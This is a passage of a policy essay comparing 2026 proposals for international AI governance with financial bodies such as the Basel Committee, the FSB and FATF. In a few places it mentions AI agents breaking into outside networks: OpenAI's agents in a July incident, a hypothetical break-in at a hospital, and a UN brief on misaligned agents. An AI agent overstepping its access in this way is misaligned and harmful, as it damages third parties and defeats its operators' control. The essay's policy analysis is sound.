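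Staying out also has a disadvantage, because the signatories in Paris will decide what a standard test report looks like without American officials present. The chip restrictions probably affect the race far more than any testing rule would. Bessent himself thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. If he is right, the United States has time for a few weeks of testing.

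### A few willing states or a text that everyone signs

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed to the G7 leaders at Évian that a coalition led by the United States set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The subjects Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed included access to frontier models and trade in chips, with China excluded. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for a forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing", which a coalition without China could hardly deliver. PYMNTS compares the coalition to NATO and sees national security displacing safety as its main purpose.

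Members of a small group can share weapons-related test results that they would never show to a rival, and they can agree on a precise method because fewer governments have to accept each phrase. If the United States belongs, the group reaches the five American laboratories. The Paris declaration, which the United States did not sign, does not reach them.

A text written for everyone can cover many countries but have little effect. The light-touch principles going before G20 leaders in Miami, where Trump and Xi both plan to be, could cover the home countries of all thirteen developers without changing what any developer does.

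The better design depends on the danger. If a model gives its users bad medical advice, the harm falls mostly on them, and strict rules in ten countries protect the people of those ten countries. If a model can help someone start an epidemic, or its agents can spread through other people's networks, a single careless developer anywhere can put other countries at risk. A club that excludes China leaves out three or more companies that could cause such a disaster, and its members' caution does little to prevent that. Excluding China might even make things worse if Beijing treats the club's standards as a weapon in the chip dispute.

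In Shenzhen, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a narrower option, starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. Neither requires a country to slow down, so the competition argument hardly applies, and both would be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If agents from a Chinese laboratory accidentally broke into an American hospital's network, a call from Beijing within the hour could help the hospital contain them and stop Washington from mistaking the intrusion for an attack.

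The United States and China already have a channel for such a call. To make it work, they need to agree on which incidents a government must report, how soon, and whether a break-in during a company's private tests counts. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible for July's break-in, so a duty to report only confirmed causes would have delayed the call until long after the damage.

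## Proposals for an international body, and the financial bodies they copy

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing excludes every other government and is used only after something has gone wrong. In the autumn of 2026, several leaders also proposed a standing international body, usually modelled on financial bodies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants an AI counterpart to the Financial Stability Board. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that small G20 working groups had agreed principles during the 2008 financial crisis that each country then applied at home, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

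Like the AI summits, the financial bodies cannot bind a state. Yet banks have raised more capital and countries have rewritten their criminal laws after these bodies asked them to.

### How the financial bodies get compliance

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its standards have no legal force until a member writes them into its own law. Its 1988 accord called for banks that operate internationally to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank with €100 billion in ordinary business loans therefore needed €8 billion of shareholders' money and similar funds to absorb losses.

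Countries felt pressure to adopt the rule because any large bank had to do business in New York and London. The United States and Britain, which supervised those markets, agreed on a capital rule in January 1987, and other governments feared that the two would impose it on foreign banks there. Japan joined the talks that year, and the committee had a common rule by 1988. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted it.

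Patricia Jackson and colleagues found in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999) that the average capital ratio of major banks in the G10 countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. This was a large rise for a voluntary agreement, but the average bank was already above the minimum when the Basel accord began, and investors were also pressing banks to hold more capital. Large members can also ignore the Basel Committee. It graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" in 2014, and the EU faced no penalty.

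The Financial Stability Board (FSB) relies on peer review. G20 leaders set it up in April 2009, and its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but members agree to let one another examine them. A team from other members studies one country, or one subject across all member countries, and the FSB publishes the report with its recommendations. It also publishes tables of which members have adopted which reforms, so a finance minister may have to explain to colleagues why their country hasn't adopted one.

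One of those reforms concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In 2009, G20 leaders promised that standardised derivatives would go through clearing houses by the end of 2012. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, so that the failure of one does not bring down the other. Most members missed the deadline, but by the time of an FSB review in 2017, clearing houses handled around 60% of interest-rate derivatives, up from about a quarter before the reforms. The FSB was only partly responsible for this increase, because its tables mainly showed which members were late, while the United States and the EU had passed binding laws with penalties.

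The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, at its 1989 summit in Paris. Evaluators from other countries read a government's laws, visit for about two weeks, and rate it on how well it follows forty recommendations and whether its system works in practice. FATF publishes the results and puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list".

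FATF does not fine countries, but banks everywhere treat customers from a listed country as riskier. They ask for more documents or drop the customers, because their own regulators will punish them for a mistake. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) of the International Monetary Fund estimated that a listing cuts the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. They tried to control for other problems that put investors off listed countries, but the true effect could be smaller. Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries also passed laws against financing terrorism sooner than unlisted ones did.

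Powerful countries have less to fear from the lists of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which name countries with weak controls on money laundering. In 2016, FATF rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies but did not list it. Congress passed an ownership disclosure law about four years later, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

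### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September 2026, a week after Carney suggested it. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, the board would evaluate models before release to check that they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do.

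If Canada's board tests models itself, it will need powers that the FSB has never had. The FSB reviews governments, and neither it nor the other two bodies inspects individual banks. The closest thing to an international bank examiner is the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area and needed binding EU law to do so. A board that copied the FSB faithfully would review how well each government supervises its developers.

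The Financial Stability Board (FSB) already works on AI, but its guidance is for banks that use the technology, not the companies that develop it. In October, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), it published twelve practices for banks adopting AI and withdrew its July advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". Such quick corrections are useful in a field that changes this fast, and a body with permanent staff can make them more easily than a summit can.

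By November, Carney was asking for less. In Shenzhen he proposed starting with monitoring and shared lessons from incidents, which is closer to what the FSB does, although he still called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon said the board had become "more urgent". Asked whether it would definitely be set up, he did not answer directly and said only that Canada was working with its allies (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). The $2 million he announced that day was for cybersecurity research at Canada's own institute.

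### The UN and G7 options

The September call proposes that UN members explore an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Developers currently judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one, so the institution would have to rely on their word or on whichever governments can test models. The call doesn't specify who would make this judgment, who would pay for the institution, or whether it could publish what it learned.

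On 22 September, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked the General Assembly to work towards a risk management framework "supported by credible and independent oversight", according to Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the idea. The United States repeated its objection a day later, when Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Some campaigners thought Guterres's call was too slow. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to it by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors.

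The G7's high-level group is still only an option in the October chair's statement. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so it will largely decide whether the group meets. That may help the idea, because Washington would run the group rather than answer to it. In June, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*). A group of senior officials could exchange warnings quickly, but nothing so far suggests that it would have staff, testers or a right to see a model.

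### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree Britain's proposed compact at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. So far it consists of the four aims he gave MPs, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls "guardrails". In September he had promised something that would be much harder to agree, "a single set of global principles and standards", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

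Politico spoke to officials and ministers about the plan in early December, and the Greek news site Enikos summarised Politico's report. Burnham and his staff were still working on the four aims the weekend before he presented them to MPs. Some in government see two stages, starting with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves. Many of these standards were already under discussion. The second stage, a formal agreement on regulation, would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both. One Labour MP complained that neither the Chinese nor the US government had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

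The timetable is also a difficulty. The Miami summit on 14 and 15 December has no separate session on AI, and detailed negotiation usually starts with the leaders' envoys over the winter. Burnham said the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He was relying on a letter in which Britain's AI institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

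The G20's Carolina Principles also run counter to the proposals for an international body. At the September meeting where the G20 agreed the principles, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked governments not to "regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", as quoted in TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Huang would call Burnham's main worry, loss of control over future systems, a hypothetical harm.

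An official told Politico that Britain would need something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition would be easier to assemble, but it would no longer be a G20 agreement, and it might well leave out both countries with leading developers.

The table shows how much of each proposal is still undecided.

| | Canada's board | UN institution | G7 high-level group | Manchester Compact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
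| Members | Undecided; Canada has consulted the G7 and "allies" | Presumably open to all UN members; undecided | Presumably the seven countries and the EU | The G20, or a smaller coalition |
| Access to models | Would test before release; legal basis undecided | Undecided | None proposed | Voluntary, with Britain's institute offering to test |
| Power to publish findings | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Developers would disclose risks; publication of test results undecided |
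| Sanction | None proposed | None proposed; it would convene states | None proposed | None proposed |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Canada would not confirm it | An idea to explore | An option in a chair's statement | Four aims and a summit date |

None of the four proposals includes a sanction. They could still work without one, because the Basel Committee, the FSB and FATF have no power to fine anyone either. But each of those three bodies could rely on someone else to penalize non-compliance, and none of the proposals identifies who would do that for AI.

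### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

In 1988 every member of the Basel Committee already licensed its banks and could demand to see their books. The committee only had to get supervisors to use existing powers in the same way. Few governments have comparable powers over a frontier developer. The EU can demand documents and impose fines, and the United States showed in June that it can effectively force a model off the market. Britain's institute, which would be central to the Manchester Compact, has to ask developers for access. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute (The Business Times, *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*).

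Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home. Britain may therefore enter the negotiations without a domestic law it could use to bring in other countries. In the Basel negotiations, the United States and Britain first agreed on their own bank capital rule, then used it to bring in the others.

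Barring an AI model also puts market pressure on the country that bars it. A bank shut out of New York in 1987 lost business it could not replace, with little effect on New York. If Britain or Canada bars an untested model, the developer loses a modest share of its sales, but the country's banks and hospitals lose a tool that their competitors and attackers may have. At Évian the Europeans were asking for access to American models, so they were poorly placed to threaten exclusion.

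Bank capital is also easier to measure than a dangerous AI ability, though harder than it looks. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked fifteen banks to calculate the capital needed for the same hypothetical trading portfolio, and their answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Three AI institutes also got differing results when they tested the same model. Regulators adopted a capital rule before anyone could measure capital perfectly, which is a point in favour of the AI proposals. But the 8% figure let supervisors state their disagreements precisely, and AI has no equivalent number.

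Financial reform also tended to follow undeniable losses. Governments set up the Basel Committee after a German bank collapsed in 1974, and took fourteen years to agree on its first capital accord. The FSB took only months to set up, but the world economy was in a severe crisis at the time. The AI incidents of 2026 frightened people but did not do comparable damage.

### What leverage governments do have

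Supporters of an AI body can reply that governments control other things that developers need.

Every leading AI developer depends on a short chip supply chain. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips, and Japanese and South Korean firms supply essential materials and memory. The Netherlands and Japan, which both signed the Paris declaration, could in theory make exports conditional on testing. Doing so would bring them into conflict with the United States, which controls parts of the same chain and uses that control mainly against China. Chips already installed would also keep working if exports stopped.

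Cloud companies could ask developers who train and run models in their data centres for proof of testing, as banks ask customers in FATF-listed countries for documents. This is the closest match to FATF, because private firms would do the enforcing. But the biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, build models themselves or have invested in companies that do. They would be policing themselves and their partners, so somebody would have to punish them when they were lax, as regulators punish banks.

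**Market access.** Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, 5% of it ($2 billion) from one country. If thorough testing there costs $100 million a year, including delays, the developer should accept the tests and stay. The threat to exclude it only works if the government would really go without the model. A group of countries with 30% of sales has more bargaining power, partly because a competitor would have good reason to serve them instead.

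The United States could also guarantee partners access to its AI in exchange for common tests and security rules. Macron argued at Évian that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. If he is right, the United States needs foreign buyers' trust and might accept such a bargain. This seems more promising than threats, because both sides would get something they have already asked for, but it would not constrain developers in countries outside the bargain.

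Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, has argued for including China. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that in late November he said governments needed to cooperate more, especially with China, on testing models before and after release, though "especially" is the article's paraphrase. China belongs to all three financial bodies, and its membership did not require its government to trust the American government about much else.

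Peer review of governments is probably the part of the financial model that could start soonest, because it needs no power over developers. It would produce something like the Commons committee's list of ten gaps in British law for every member. A published table of results by country would embarrass several of the leaders who signed the September call. The American and Chinese governments could still ignore a bad rating, as the EU did in 2014.

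### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN already has two bodies devoted to AI, a scientific panel and a companion dialogue, but neither carries out inspections. The General Assembly appointed the forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The members serve until February 2029 and report each year on the evidence about AI's opportunities and risks. The American delegate called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

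The panel has been quicker than its yearly timetable suggests, publishing a brief on misaligned agents that covered the Hugging Face break-in as the General Assembly opened in September. The panel can give delegates from countries without an AI institute a source of information independent of AI companies. But its job is to synthesise existing research, so it depends on what developers and institutes choose to publish.

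The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a conference for governments, companies and civil society. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told governments there not to wait until all 193 members agreed on a common framework. She was talking about protecting children, but the same reasoning applies to frontier models, and it does little to support the case for a universal forum.

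The General Assembly is due to meet on AI on 15 December, the day the G20 leaders finish meeting in Miami. The dialogue then moves to New York in May 2027, six months before the Manchester summit. Most developing countries are outside the G20, so the New York meeting may be their best chance to influence the Compact before the envoys settle most of its wording.
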